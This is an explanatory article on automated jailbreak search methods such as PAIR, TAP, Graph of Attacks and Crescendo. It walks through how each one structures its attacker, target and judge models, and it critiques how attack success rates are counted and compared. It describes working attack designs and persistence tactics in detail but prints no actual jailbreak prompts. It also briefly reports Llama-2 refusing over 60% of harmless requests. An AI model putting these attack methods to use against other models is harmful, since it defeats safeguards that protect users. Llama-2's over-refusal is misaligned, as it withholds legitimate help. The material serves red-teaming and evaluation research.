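# Automated jailbreak search with attacker models, and what its success rates measure

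## What an attack success rate is

Automated jailbreak search tests the safeguards of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One language model writes a prompt meant to get a second model to produce harmful material. A judge, usually a third model, checks the answer, and if the judge rejects it, the first model rewrites the prompt and tries again. Researchers run this search for every item on a list of harmful requests and report the percentage on which it succeeded, called the attack success rate (ASR). They use the ASR to rank attacks and to compare the safety of models.

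### Refusals, jailbreaks and black-box access

A language model first learns from enormous quantities of text, some of it objectionable. Developers then add safety training, in which the model learns to decline harmful requests, often from human ratings of its answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and does not carry it out. This worked fairly well against undisguised requests even in 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, gave 388 such requests to commercial models of that year. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while Claude 2 and PaLM-2 complied with none.

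A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give a forbidden answer, and the word also covers the answer itself. Zou and colleagues found jailbreaks by using the internal parameters of freely downloadable models to compute a string of characters to add to the request. This requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read the responses. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) showed in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* that black-box access can be enough. In their method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a language model rewrites prompts in ordinary English, and it often needed fewer than twenty tries. Later designs, such as the tree search TAP and various graph searches, organise the rewriting differently but keep the same three roles.

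The model under test is the target. The attacker model writes the prompts and, from the second attempt on, uses a record of its earlier prompts, the target's answers and the judge's verdicts. In PAIR, the target has no such record because each prompt starts a new conversation. The judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa et al., 2025), a survey of the field, describes the same loop of prompt, verdict and revision in a family of methods. According to the survey, the judge can range from a list of keywords to a trained text classifier or another general-purpose language model. People can also judge the answers, but they cost more.

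Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the attacker's task as a single condition. Given a target LLM and a harmful goal G, find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

The search looks for an answer that the judge accepts, and the success condition does not separately require the answer to be harmful. How often an accepted answer is a real jailbreak depends on how accurate the judge is.

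### Three lists of harmful requests

The goal G, here called a request, normally comes from a published list, and three lists recur throughout the literature.

Zou and colleagues made AdvBench for their 2023 paper. It contains exact harmful strings for a model to reproduce and about 500 harmful instructions. Jailbreak searches use the instructions, which an uncensored language model generated from examples that Zou and colleagues had written. *Behind the Mask* (2025) counts 520 instructions and says that the set is still widely used and that most of its requests state their harmful purpose openly. The requests are also repetitive, and *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counts 24 that contain the word "bomb". Because of the duplicates, Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on a subset of 50, which later studies have reused. Each request in that subset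 accounts for two percentage points of the ASR.

HarmBench is larger and more carefully made. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide to write 510 requests by hand. Of these, 110 come with an image. The other 400 are text only: 200 standard requests in the style of AdvBench, 100 that ask for copyrighted material, and 100 contextual requests, which supply some background and then ask for something harmful that refers to it. The team included the contextual requests because a web search can satisfy so many of the requests in older datasets. One team member used Google to try to satisfy 20 randomly drawn requests from AdvBench and 20 from the contextual set, and succeeded with half of the AdvBench requests and none of the contextual ones. The team also dropped or altered requests that many people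 would make for innocent reasons, and reserved 410 of the 510 as a test set that may not be used to tune attacks or defences.

JailbreakBench, also from 2024, has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of them, took 18 from AdvBench and drew the other 27 from HarmBench and a 2023 competition that preceded it. They made sure that every request was unique and that a text answer could fulfil it, which they say is not true of many older sets. Each harmful request also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, to detect models that refuse too much. Llama-2, which looked very robust to some attacks, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

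The three lists are therefore related, so similar results on two of them are weaker confirmation than they would be if the lists were independent. Studies that name the same list may also use different sets of requests. HarmBench has 510 requests in its original paper but 159 in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026).

### Requests, not attempts

As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, an attack success rate (ASR) is in practice the share of goals that an attack achieves, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. PAIR in its standard setting may send the target up to 90 prompts for one request, and one accepted answer is enough for the request to count as a success. The definition of any ASR therefore includes a rule for combining attempts, and a different rule gives a different number from the same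 answers.

Suppose an attack tries each of three prompts once on each of four requests, A to D. The first prompt works on A only, the second on B and C, the third on C only, and none works on D.

| Rule | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeed | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| First prompt only, one answer per request | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Best single prompt, the same for every request | 2 of 4 | 50% |
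| Any of the three prompts may succeed | 3 of 4 | 75% |

The last row is the ASR of PAIR and its successors. In symbols, let J(i,k) be 1 if the judge accepts the answer to attempt k on request i, and 0 if not. For n requests with up to K attempts each,

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxₖ J(i,k).

The third row reverses the order of the two operations, averaging over requests first and then picking the best prompt. The second row is a one-shot success rate, so it involves no maximum.

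Authors do not agree on names for these rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one jailbreak paper uses the widely used label "Top-1" for the third row's rule, while another uses it for the fourth row's. Mazeika and colleagues formally define ASR as the percentage of test cases that succeed. This equals the share of requests only if the attack submits one final prompt per request.

The choice of counting rule also affects results on real data. Zou and colleagues tried four of their character strings on the 388 requests. Against the early 2023 version of GPT-4, the best single string succeeded on 34.5% of requests. When they counted a request as a success if any of the four strings worked, the rate rose to 46.9%. The same change raised the rate against PaLM-2 from 36.1% to 66.0%.

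### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft presented their argument in a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They draw on the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as democracy.

Their running comparison is a medical trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment might be alive, compared with 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial. Doctors care about future patients, so they treat each percentage as an estimate of the survival rate in the wider patient population. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated an estimand. Whether the treatment is *better* is a separate judgement, which may also depend on side effects or cost.

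Now suppose the trial had recorded survival after two years for the new treatment and after three for the standard one. The comparison would be unfair however many patients took part. Everyone who survives three years has also survived two, so the shorter period would favour the new treatment even if it worked no better. Comparing an attack that may succeed on any of several hundred attempts with an attack that gets only one is unfair in the same way.

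For jailbreaks, the estimand comes from what Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- a success criterion *s*, which fixes what kinds of answer to a given request are truly undesirable, as an expert applying a developer's policy might rule;
- a distribution *D* of requests, the population of harmful goals about which one wants to draw a conclusion;
- a set of conditions *C*, covering the attacker's access, information and resources.

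Together with a rule for combining attempts, these define the attack success probability α. If one success among K attempts is enough,

α = P(at least one of the K answers meets *s*),

where the request comes at random from *D* and the attack runs under *C*. Nobody observes α. An experiment puts a judge in the place of *s* and a finite list, such as JailbreakBench's 100 requests, in the place of *D*, and the resulting ASR is an estimate.

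The medical analogy is weakest at *D*. A trial can recruit from an existing population of patients, but the makers of these lists wrote their requests, took them from older lists or, for AdvBench, generated them with a language model. Chouldechova and colleagues mention one distribution that would have a clear meaning, the harmful requests that users send to a deployed system, but none of the three lists is a sample of it.

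On this account, two rates can be compared if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. The 2023 results of Zou and colleagues contain a small failure of this kind. They set the GPT and Claude models to give one fixed answer per prompt, but drew eight answers from PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of the eight complied. PaLM-2's 66.0% and GPT-4's 46.9% therefore measure different things, although they appear in the same table. Success criteria can also differ. HarmBench's rules count a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the resulting computer code would not run, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safeguards from its competence. When Chao and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a judge for PAIR, they counted only answers that it scored ten out of ten,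 a score reserved for full and detailed compliance.

The other requirement is measurement validity, which means that each ASR has to measure its own estimand accurately. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) separates two ways in which judges can disagree: they may define success differently, or they may share a definition but make different mistakes. The first is a problem of coherence, because the judges are measuring different things, and the second is a problem of validity, because they are measuring the same thing with different errors. A precise definition does not help if it is the wrong one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a criterion that counts an answer as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus".

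HarmBench and JailbreakBench both set out to provide a standard procedure, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for comparing scores. If a developer has trained the newer version of a system on the test items, the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing, even though the test is unchanged. A study of toxic speech in Canada needs different instruments for English and French, but it can still compare the two if one definition of toxic speech governs both. Standardisation does remove some accidental differences between studies, so the argument is a reason to supplement shared benchmarks rather than abandon them.

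### Three claims that rest on the same number

How much of this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the rate. The combining rule and the distribution of requests don't matter for the weakest claim, that an attack found a harmful answer. One real case establishes that claim, and a competent reader can confirm the case by reading the answer. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of testing an "existence proof" and exclude it from their criticism. Finding no harmful answer doesn't prove that none exists, since the search may have been poor.

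A claim that attack A beats attack B compares two estimands. Both attacks should have the same target, requests, success criterion and number of attempts, or the paper should argue that any difference doesn't distort the comparison. The judge must also be about as reliable on A's answers as on B's. If A tends to produce confused answers that the judge mistakes for compliance, it will look stronger than it is.

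Which of two models looks safer can depend on the attack used to test them. In the 2024 JailbreakBench results, PAIR succeeded on none of the 100 requests against Llama-2 and on 34% against GPT-4, which makes Llama-2 look much safer. A second attack, which combines a hand-tuned prompt with a random search for characters to add, succeeded on 90% against Llama-2 and 78% against GPT-4. JailbreakBench used the same requests and the same judge for both attacks, yet the order of the models reversed. Either pair of rates may be a fair estimate of how the two models hold up against that attack, but calling one model safer in general also requires an argument about which attacks the models will actually face.

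## How chain, tree and graph searches work

PAIR, TAP and Graph of Attacks all repeat the cycle of prompt, answer and verdict. They differ in what the attacker model can read when it writes the next prompt and in how the search chooses which prompts to send. PAIR runs separate chains of revisions, TAP grows a tree and drops its weaker branches, and Graph of Attacks gives each branch part of the other branches' records.

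A search of this kind can raise the ASR by giving the target many chances to fail on each request, and by refinement, which means using earlier failures to write better prompts. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects with ablations, in which they remove one component of a method and measure what changes.

### PAIR runs many short chains

PAIR first gives the attacker model a long standing instruction, called a system prompt. It contains the request, describes the task and the required format, suggests a general style of persuasion and includes some examples. After that, Chao and colleagues repeat four steps:

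1. Generation: the attacker model writes a short assessment of what went wrong last time and then a new prompt. In the first cycle there is nothing to assess.
2. Answer: the target receives the prompt as the opening of a new conversation and replies.
3. Scoring: the judge reads the prompt and the answer and gives a score.
4. Refinement: if the score counts as a success, the search stops and returns the prompt. Otherwise the prompt, the answer and the score go into the attacker model's record, and the cycle starts again.

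In symbols, let C be the attacker model's record, and let q_A and q_T be the probability distributions from which the attacker model and the target draw their text. One cycle is then

P ~ q_A(C), R ~ q_T(P), S = JUDGE(P, R),

and a failed cycle adds [P, R, S] to C. The target's answer depends on P alone, so ten earlier refusals make it no more cautious at the eleventh prompt. For the same reason a successful prompt does not need the conversation that led to it, so a tester can send it unchanged to another model.

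Chao and colleagues call one such chain a stream. They run N streams side by side and stop each after at most K cycles, so one request uses up to N × K target calls. The defaults in the 2024 revision of their paper are N = 30 and K = 3, which allows 90 calls. They divide the streams among three versions of the system prompt, each with its own style of persuasion. The streams share no information, so the attacker model can repeat in one stream a mistake it has already made in the other 29.

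The 2024 revision tested PAIR on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench. Mixtral, a freely downloadable model, wrote the prompts, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, was the judge. The ASR was 88% against Vicuna, an open chatbot with few safeguards, 73% against Gemini, 51% against GPT-3.5, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2 and 0% against Claude-2. All of these targets date from 2023, so the rates don't describe current models. The rates also depend on the setup. The original 2023 version used 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge. In that setup, PAIR reached 100% against Vicuna, 62% against GPT-4, 10% against Llama-2 and 6% against Claude-2.

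PAIR took 34 seconds on average to find a jailbreak against Vicuna, at a cost of about three cents. The character-string attack by Zou and colleagues took 1.8 hours on a specialised processor.

Chao and colleagues also tried PAIR's prompts on targets with added defences. SmoothLLM, which sends several randomly altered copies of a prompt to the target, cut the ASR against GPT-4 from 48% to 25%. A filter that blocks improbable-looking text cut it only to 40%, since the prompts are ordinary English. In both tests, PAIR had found its prompts by attacking the undefended model, so these figures measure how often finished prompts still work against a defence. A search that used the defended model's answers might do better.

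### How much refinement adds to PAIR

Chao and colleagues' ablation gives only limited support to their claim that PAIR "critically relies on the interaction" between the attacker model and the target. They ran streams to a depth of twelve, with Mixtral attacking Vicuna, and recorded the cycle in which each success came. Jailbreaks were most likely at the first or second call to the target, and greater depth brought diminishing returns. Beyond 50 cycles, results got worse because the attacker model became stuck in a loop. PAIR therefore defaults to 30 shallow streams instead of a few deep ones.

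Refinement plays no part in a success at the first call, because the attacker model has not yet read any answer from the target. With 30 streams, each request gets up to 30 such unrefined prompts. If each had an independent 7% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.93³⁰, or about 89%, which is roughly the rate PAIR reached against Vicuna. The prompts are not really independent, so this is an illustration and not an estimate, but it shows that a search can reach a high ASR without learning from failure.

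The timing of successes can also make refinement look weaker than it is. A success at the second call already includes one revision. A stream reaches its third cycle only if the first two prompts failed, so the requests left in later cycles tend to be harder. A cleaner test would make the same number of target calls with only unrefined prompts and compare the two success rates.

Two further ablations each removed part of the attacker model's system prompt. The default version reached an ASR of 93% against Vicuna. The ASR was 87% without the instruction to assess the previous attempt and 76% without the examples of successful prompts, which suggests that both components help and that the examples help more.

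However, the paper's comparison of attacker models gives 88% for what appears to be the same default setup, with Mixtral again attacking Vicuna. The average number of target calls per success also differs, at 10.0 in one table and 13.0 in the other. The text around the tables does not explain the gap. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), reprints the PAIR paper as a chapter. There the caption for the 88% table specifies 30 streams, three cycles and 100 requests, while the caption for the 93% table specifies none of these, so the two runs may have used different settings. The five-point gap could also easily be due to chance, because the difference in ASR between two runs on 100 requests each has a standard error of up to about four points.

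The measured effect of each ablation depends on the baseline. Removing the assessment step lowers the success rate by six points if the default rate is 93%, but by only one if it is 88%. Removing the examples lowers it by at least twelve points with either baseline. Both variants kept the record of earlier prompts and answers, so neither tests refinement as a whole.

More recent studies test it more directly. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an attack that chooses among 17 kinds of revision at every step. With a choice rule trained by reinforcement learning, the attack succeeded on 96% of requests against Qwen3-8B and needed 1.71 turns on average. When it picked revisions at random, the ASR fell to 64% and the average rose to 4.53 turns. Guidance therefore added 32 points, although random revision alone achieved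 two thirds of the guided rate. PAIR's attacker model has no such training, so its own revisions may help less.

*IterInject* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. On one measure of harm, a prepared starting text raised the success rate to 24.2% without any iteration, and iteration from the raw prompt reached 18.3%. Combining the two reached 66.7%, much more than the sum of the separate rates. Also giving the attacker model the complete history of its attempts raised the rate only to 69.2%. If jailbreaks behave similarly, refinement works best on an already promising prompt, which would also fit the importance of the examples in PAIR's system prompt.

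Early success is still common against much newer models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran PAIR against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with eight streams of up to twelve cycles. The study's iterative attacks usually succeeded within one or two refinement steps and gained little from further steps. The 2024 choice to favor short chains in PAIR therefore still seems sound, but the finding doesn't show how many of the early successes needed any feedback.

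### TAP branches and prunes

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) identified two weaknesses in PAIR. Different streams often began with prompts that followed nearly identical strategies, probably because the attacker model starts every stream from the same record. Most of the prompts the attacker model wrote were also off-topic, meaning they no longer asked for the same thing as the original request. For example, a request about cutting down a stop sign might become a question about repairing one.

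Their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), stores the search as a tree. Each node holds a prompt and the record of attempts that led to it. Three numbers set the size of the tree: the branching factor b, which is how many revisions the attacker model writes from each leaf; the width w, which is how many leaves survive a round; and the depth d, which limits the number of rounds. One round has five steps:

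1. Branching: for every current leaf, the attacker model reads that leaf's record and writes b new prompts.
2. Off-topic pruning: the judge compares each new prompt with the request and deletes those that ask for something else. The target never receives them.
3. Querying: the target answers each remaining prompt in a new conversation.
4. Scoring: the judge scores every answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search as a success.
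5. Width pruning: if more than w leaves remain, the search keeps the w with the highest scores and deletes the others.

The defaults are b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. Before any off-topic pruning, the first round has 4 prompts and the second 16. Width pruning then cuts the tree to 10 leaves, so each later round starts with up to 40 prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues give w × b × d = 400 as the upper limit on target calls for one request.

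PAIR is the special case of tree search with b = 1 and no pruning of either kind. The tree is then a single branch that grows longer each round, which is one PAIR stream. PAIR's recommended setup runs a number of these trees independently, each for at most three rounds.

The judge in TAP also selects which prompts are sent to the target, and a low score from it can end a branch of the search. In PAIR, a low score is only added to the record given to the attacker model.

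Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on the 50-request AdvBench subset. Vicuna wrote the prompts for both, and a score of 10 from GPT-4 counted as success. The targets in the table are models from 2023 and 2024.

| Target | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: average target calls | TAP: ASR | TAP: average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
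| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

TAP had the higher ASR against every target in the table and usually needed fewer calls, though it used more than twice as many as PAIR against Claude 3 Opus. These call averages include failed requests, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues believe that those in the original PAIR paper cover only successes. The methods also had different limits. PAIR evidently stopped at 60 calls, since it averaged exactly 60.0 against Llama-2 and never succeeded. An ordinary ASR does not account for such differences in effort, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out.

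The size of TAP's advantage over PAIR depends on who judges the answers. Against GPT-4-Turbo, TAP led by 40 points when GPT-4 was the judge, but by 18 points when Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the answers themselves without knowing which method had produced each one.

Some successful prompts also work on other models. Of the 42 prompts that TAP found against GPT-4-Turbo, 34 succeeded against GPT-4o, 24 against GPT-4, six against Claude 3 Opus and none against Llama-2. In this test the judge scored each case ten times, and a single verdict of success was enough. That rule can only raise the success rate compared with judging each case once, so these counts are not directly comparable with the ASRs in the table.

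### What branching and pruning contribute

Mehrotra and colleagues ran two reduced versions of TAP against GPT-4-Turbo to see which part accounts for its performance. The last row repeats their PAIR result for the same target and requests.

| Version | Prompts per leaf | Off-topic pruning | ASR | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 4 | yes | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without off-topic pruning | 4 | no | 72% | 55.4 |
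| Without branching | 1 | yes | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 1 | no | 44% | 47.1 |

Off-topic pruning mainly saves calls to the target model. Without it, TAP needed more than twice as many calls and succeeded on 72% of requests instead of 84%. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that success fell because off-topic prompts can take up all ten places at the end of a round, crowding out useful ones. They also found that an off-topic prompt in the record makes the next prompt more likely to be off-topic. However, the 12-point difference is six requests on this test set, and could be due to chance variation between the two runs.

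The effect of branching is too large for that explanation. Without branching, the method succeeded on 48% of requests, 36 points below the full version. A single chain makes far fewer target calls than a tree, so Mehrotra and colleagues ran the version without branching 40 times on each request and counted a success if any run succeeded. The tree still did much better than the chain did with these repeated attempts.

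These chains were probably very short, judging by the published averages. At 33.1 calls per request, the 50 requests used about 1,655 calls. Even if all of them went to the 26 requests that failed, those requests averaged at most 64 calls each across 40 runs, or about 1.6 per run, although the depth limit allowed ten rounds. A likely reason is that the off-topic filter often rejected the only prompt in a round and left nothing to send. So the ablation compares a tree to many very short chains, and does not show how a long chain with the same pruning would have done.

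Removing branching also disables the step that keeps the highest-scoring leaves, because a tree with one leaf never exceeds the width limit of ten. The 36 points therefore reflect both the greater variety of prompts and the selection of the better ones. Separating these effects would require a version that branches but picks its surviving leaves at random.

The large gap between tree and chain did not reappear in 2026. Franco ran a much smaller tree, with b = 3, w = 4 and d = 3, on 7,826 requests and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it. TAP succeeded on 8.52% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.02% against Fable 5. PAIR, which was allowed more target calls, reached 7.66% and 4.70%. The comparison is rough because the PAIR runs covered fewer requests and the campaign against Fable 5 reached only about half of the subcategories, but it shows nothing close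 to TAP's 40-point lead against GPT-4-Turbo.

Franco's study also included a persuasion attack that rewords each request once, without feedback. It succeeded on 3.00% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5, well below TAP's rates. Against the newer Fable 5.1 it reached 7.63%, only about one percentage point below TAP's 8.75%. The Fable 5.1 round used a different attacker model, which may account for part of the change. Even so, the benefit of a full tree search over a single rewording varies by target.

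### Graph of Attacks shares failures between branches

In TAP, the attacker model writes each new prompt using only the history of that prompt's branch. Mehrotra and colleagues chose this so that separate branches could follow separate strategies. The disadvantage is that the attacker model may try an approach in one branch after it has already failed in another.

*Graph of Attacks* (Akbar-Tajari, Pilehvar and Mahmoody, 2025) relaxes this separation with a method called GoAT, which also lets the attacker model read nearby attempts from other branches. A new prompt can draw on any node within 2h − 1 links, where h is an adjustable setting. The default of h = 3 allows five links, which includes prompts that share a parent with the new one or only a grandparent. In one of the paper's worked examples, the attacker model reads the failures of three branches and combines them into a prompt that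 succeeds.

In each round of the published algorithm, the attacker model uses the shared record to write B new prompts for every current node. GPT-4, acting as a filter, scores how closely each prompt matches the request. The search discards prompts below a threshold and keeps the d most relevant of the rest. The target answers these, and a judge, also GPT-4, scores the answers. A score above a second threshold ends the search. Otherwise, all the new prompts, answers and scores go into the shared record. Akbar-Tajari and colleagues use B = 3 and d = 10 and allow ten rounds.

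| | PAIR | TAP | Graph of Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker model reads | Its own chain | Its own branch | Nearby nodes on any branch |
| Selection before the target answers | None | Deletes off-topic prompts | Keeps the 10 most relevant prompts |
| Selection after the target answers | None | Keeps the 10 highest-scoring leaves | None |
| Most target calls per request | 90 | 400 | 100 |

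The last two rows, which follow from the published pseudocode and default settings, show a second difference from TAP, unrelated to sharing. TAP continues with the prompts whose answers scored best, while GoAT chooses which prompts to keep before the target has answered any of them. In GoAT, the judge's scores affect later rounds only because the attacker model can read them. Akbar-Tajari and colleagues mention a concurrent method, Graph of Attacks with Pruning, which also extends TAP to a graph but, like TAP, keeps the top-scoring leaves.

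On the same 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna as the attacker model, GoAT's reported ASR was 98% against the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna (96% for TAP), 94% against GPT-4 (90%), 20% against Llama-2 (4%) and 68% against Claude 3 (60%). GoAT's lead over TAP is therefore one request on Vicuna and two on GPT-4. On Llama-2, GoAT succeeded on ten requests and TAP on two. Against GPT-4, GoAT averaged 34.3 target calls, more than TAP's 28.8.

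GoAT's 68% success rate against Claude 3 in the main table is unreliable. Another table in the paper, which compares attacker models, gives 12% for apparently the same setup, with Vicuna writing the prompts. The main table also reports an average of 109.3 target calls for Claude 3, although ten rounds of at most ten prompts allow no more than 100. Akbar-Tajari and colleagues do not explain either discrepancy.

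The comparison to earlier methods also has problems. The PAIR figures, and all the TAP figures except those for Vicuna, are identical to those Mehrotra and colleagues published, down to the average number of calls. It seems that Akbar-Tajari and colleagues copied them instead of running the attacks again. If so, the judging differed, because a July 2024 version of GPT-4 and three human annotators judged GoAT's results. The paper is also inconsistent about the annotators' role. In one place they decide only the cases in which GPT-4 was unsure, and in another they assess every answer that does not open with a standard refusal.

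No experiment isolates the effect of sharing. GoAT also gives its attacker model richer examples than TAP does, including the steps that led to earlier successful prompts, and uses a stricter relevance filter. The closest thing to a test is the comparison used to choose GoAT's settings. On 20 requests, with B = 3 and d = 10, the ASR was 10% at h = 2, 35% at h = 3 and 30% at h = 4. A wider view may have helped, but the first two rates differ by only five requests, and a larger h also gives the attacker model more of its own branch to read. Akbar-Tajari and colleagues also drew these 20 requests from the 50 used for the final results, so the chosen settings may fit those 50 unusually well.

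Changing the attacker model raised the ASR more than replacing the tree with a graph did. Against Llama-2, moving from TAP to GoAT raised the ASR from 4% to 20%. Using Mixtral instead of Vicuna to write GoAT's prompts raised it from 20% to 62% and reduced the average number of target calls from 62.7 to 28.1. An ASR reported for "graph search" therefore partly measures the attacker model.

### Strategy libraries and longer conversations

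PAIR, TAP and Graph of Attacks start each request from scratch, apart from the fixed examples in their instructions. AutoDAN-Turbo (2024) keeps a library of strategies. When a later attempt scores higher than an earlier one, a separate language model describes what changed, and the description is saved as a strategy. On new requests, the attacker model looks up strategies that helped after similar answers from the target. CoP (2025) combines stored principles to rewrite a prompt, and continues from the new version only if the judge's score has risen. MAJIC (2025) has a fixed pool of disguises and learns which one to try after another has failed. In tests on GPT-4o, versions of MAJIC that used the pool in a set order or at random still had a higher ASR than most of the strong competing attacks, with fewer target calls. Much of the benefit may therefore come from what a library contains rather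 than how it is searched. Libraries that grow during testing also make the ASR harder to interpret, because success on one request can depend on which requests came before it. The target calls used to build the library may also be left out of the average number of calls per request.

Other attackers hold a conversation with the target over several turns, which Chao and colleagues suggested as future work on PAIR. Each reply then depends on all the previous prompts and replies as well as the latest prompt, so R_t ~ q_T(P₁, R₁, …, P_t). Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, opens with harmless questions and moves toward the request in small steps that build on the target's own replies. If the target refuses, the attack can go back and try a different continuation. Every turn is a target call, so a ten-turn conversation uses as many calls as ten separate PAIR prompts, even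 if a study records it as a single attempt. A judge that reads only the last reply can miss harmful material spread over several replies that each look acceptable.

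## How the query budget changes the rate

### At least one success in K tries

An attack that may send the target many prompts can succeed through persistence alone. Let p be the chance that one try at a given request succeeds, and suppose that the tries are independent, so that a failure leaves the odds of the next try unchanged. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

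1 − (1 − p)^K.

Even a very small p gives a high success rate with enough tries. If one answer in a hundred is harmful, the chance of getting at least one is about 10% after 10 tries, 40% after 50 and 98% after 392.

The tries are independent when a tester repeatedly sends the same prompt to a target that picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature 0 the target always picks the most probable next word, so a repeated prompt normally gets the same answer, and fifty tries are no more likely to succeed than one. In PAIR and TAP, each new prompt depends on earlier answers, so the formula is only a rough guide for them.

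An ASR is an average over requests, and p differs from one request to the next. With K tries at each of n requests, the expected rate is

(1/n) · Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K].

Two models can have the same one-shot success rate of 20% but different patterns of compliance. Model A complies with every request with probability 0.2 on each attempt, while Model B always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the others.

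| Tries per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 20% |

A test with one try per request can't distinguish model A from model B, but a persistent attacker eventually succeeds on every request with A and on only a fifth of them with B. These two models give the highest and lowest rates possible for the same one-shot rate. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^K flattens as p rises, so for a given average p, the rate after K tries is highest when all requests have the same p, and any spread lowers it. It can't fall below the one-shot rate, because extra tries can't undo a success. A one-shot rate of 20% is therefore compatible with any rate from 20% to nearly 100% after fifty tries.

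How two real models compare can also depend on the number of answers sampled per request. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, attacked two freely downloadable models with the character-string method of Zou and colleagues, using 100 HarmBench requests. With one answer per request, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests against Gemma 3 1B and 37% against Llama 3.1 8B, so Gemma looked safer. With fifty answers per request, the rates were 87% and 79%. The reversal rests on a difference of only eight requests, but Gemma's 17-point advantage had clearly disappeared.

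### Plain repetition as a baseline

Chouldechova and colleagues found a particularly uneven comparison in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack called generation exploitation. The attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target chooses its words. It reached an ASR of 89% against Llama-2 13B, compared with 31% for the character-string attack. But generation exploitation collected eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model selected the most promising one for the judge. The character-string attack improved its string over 500 steps and then collected a single answer. The gap between a best-of-392 rate and a one-shot rate doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have tried 392 of the 500 strings that the character-string attack produced along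 the way.

They then reran the experiment with 49 answers per request at every setting. On Llama-2 13B, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. The explanation is the same as for models A and B. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. The average hardly changed, but more requests could now succeed if an attacker kept trying. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make the model more vulnerable, but this was mostly untrue for a single answer.

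A third case tests whether elaborate attacks do better than repeating the unmodified request. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave each method about fifty tries per request, but tried the unmodified requests, which served as a baseline, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests fifty tries as well. Against Llama-2-7B, one of the safest models in that study, at least one try succeeded on 83% of the 160 requests at temperature 2.0. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

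The 83% warrants some caution. The two teams used different judges. The requests were also fairly easy, since Chu and colleagues reported 31% success for a single plain try on this model, and some are for content that a provider's policy doesn't forbid. The later paper's main text names the 7B version of Llama-2 as the target, but an appendix names the 13B version for these requests.

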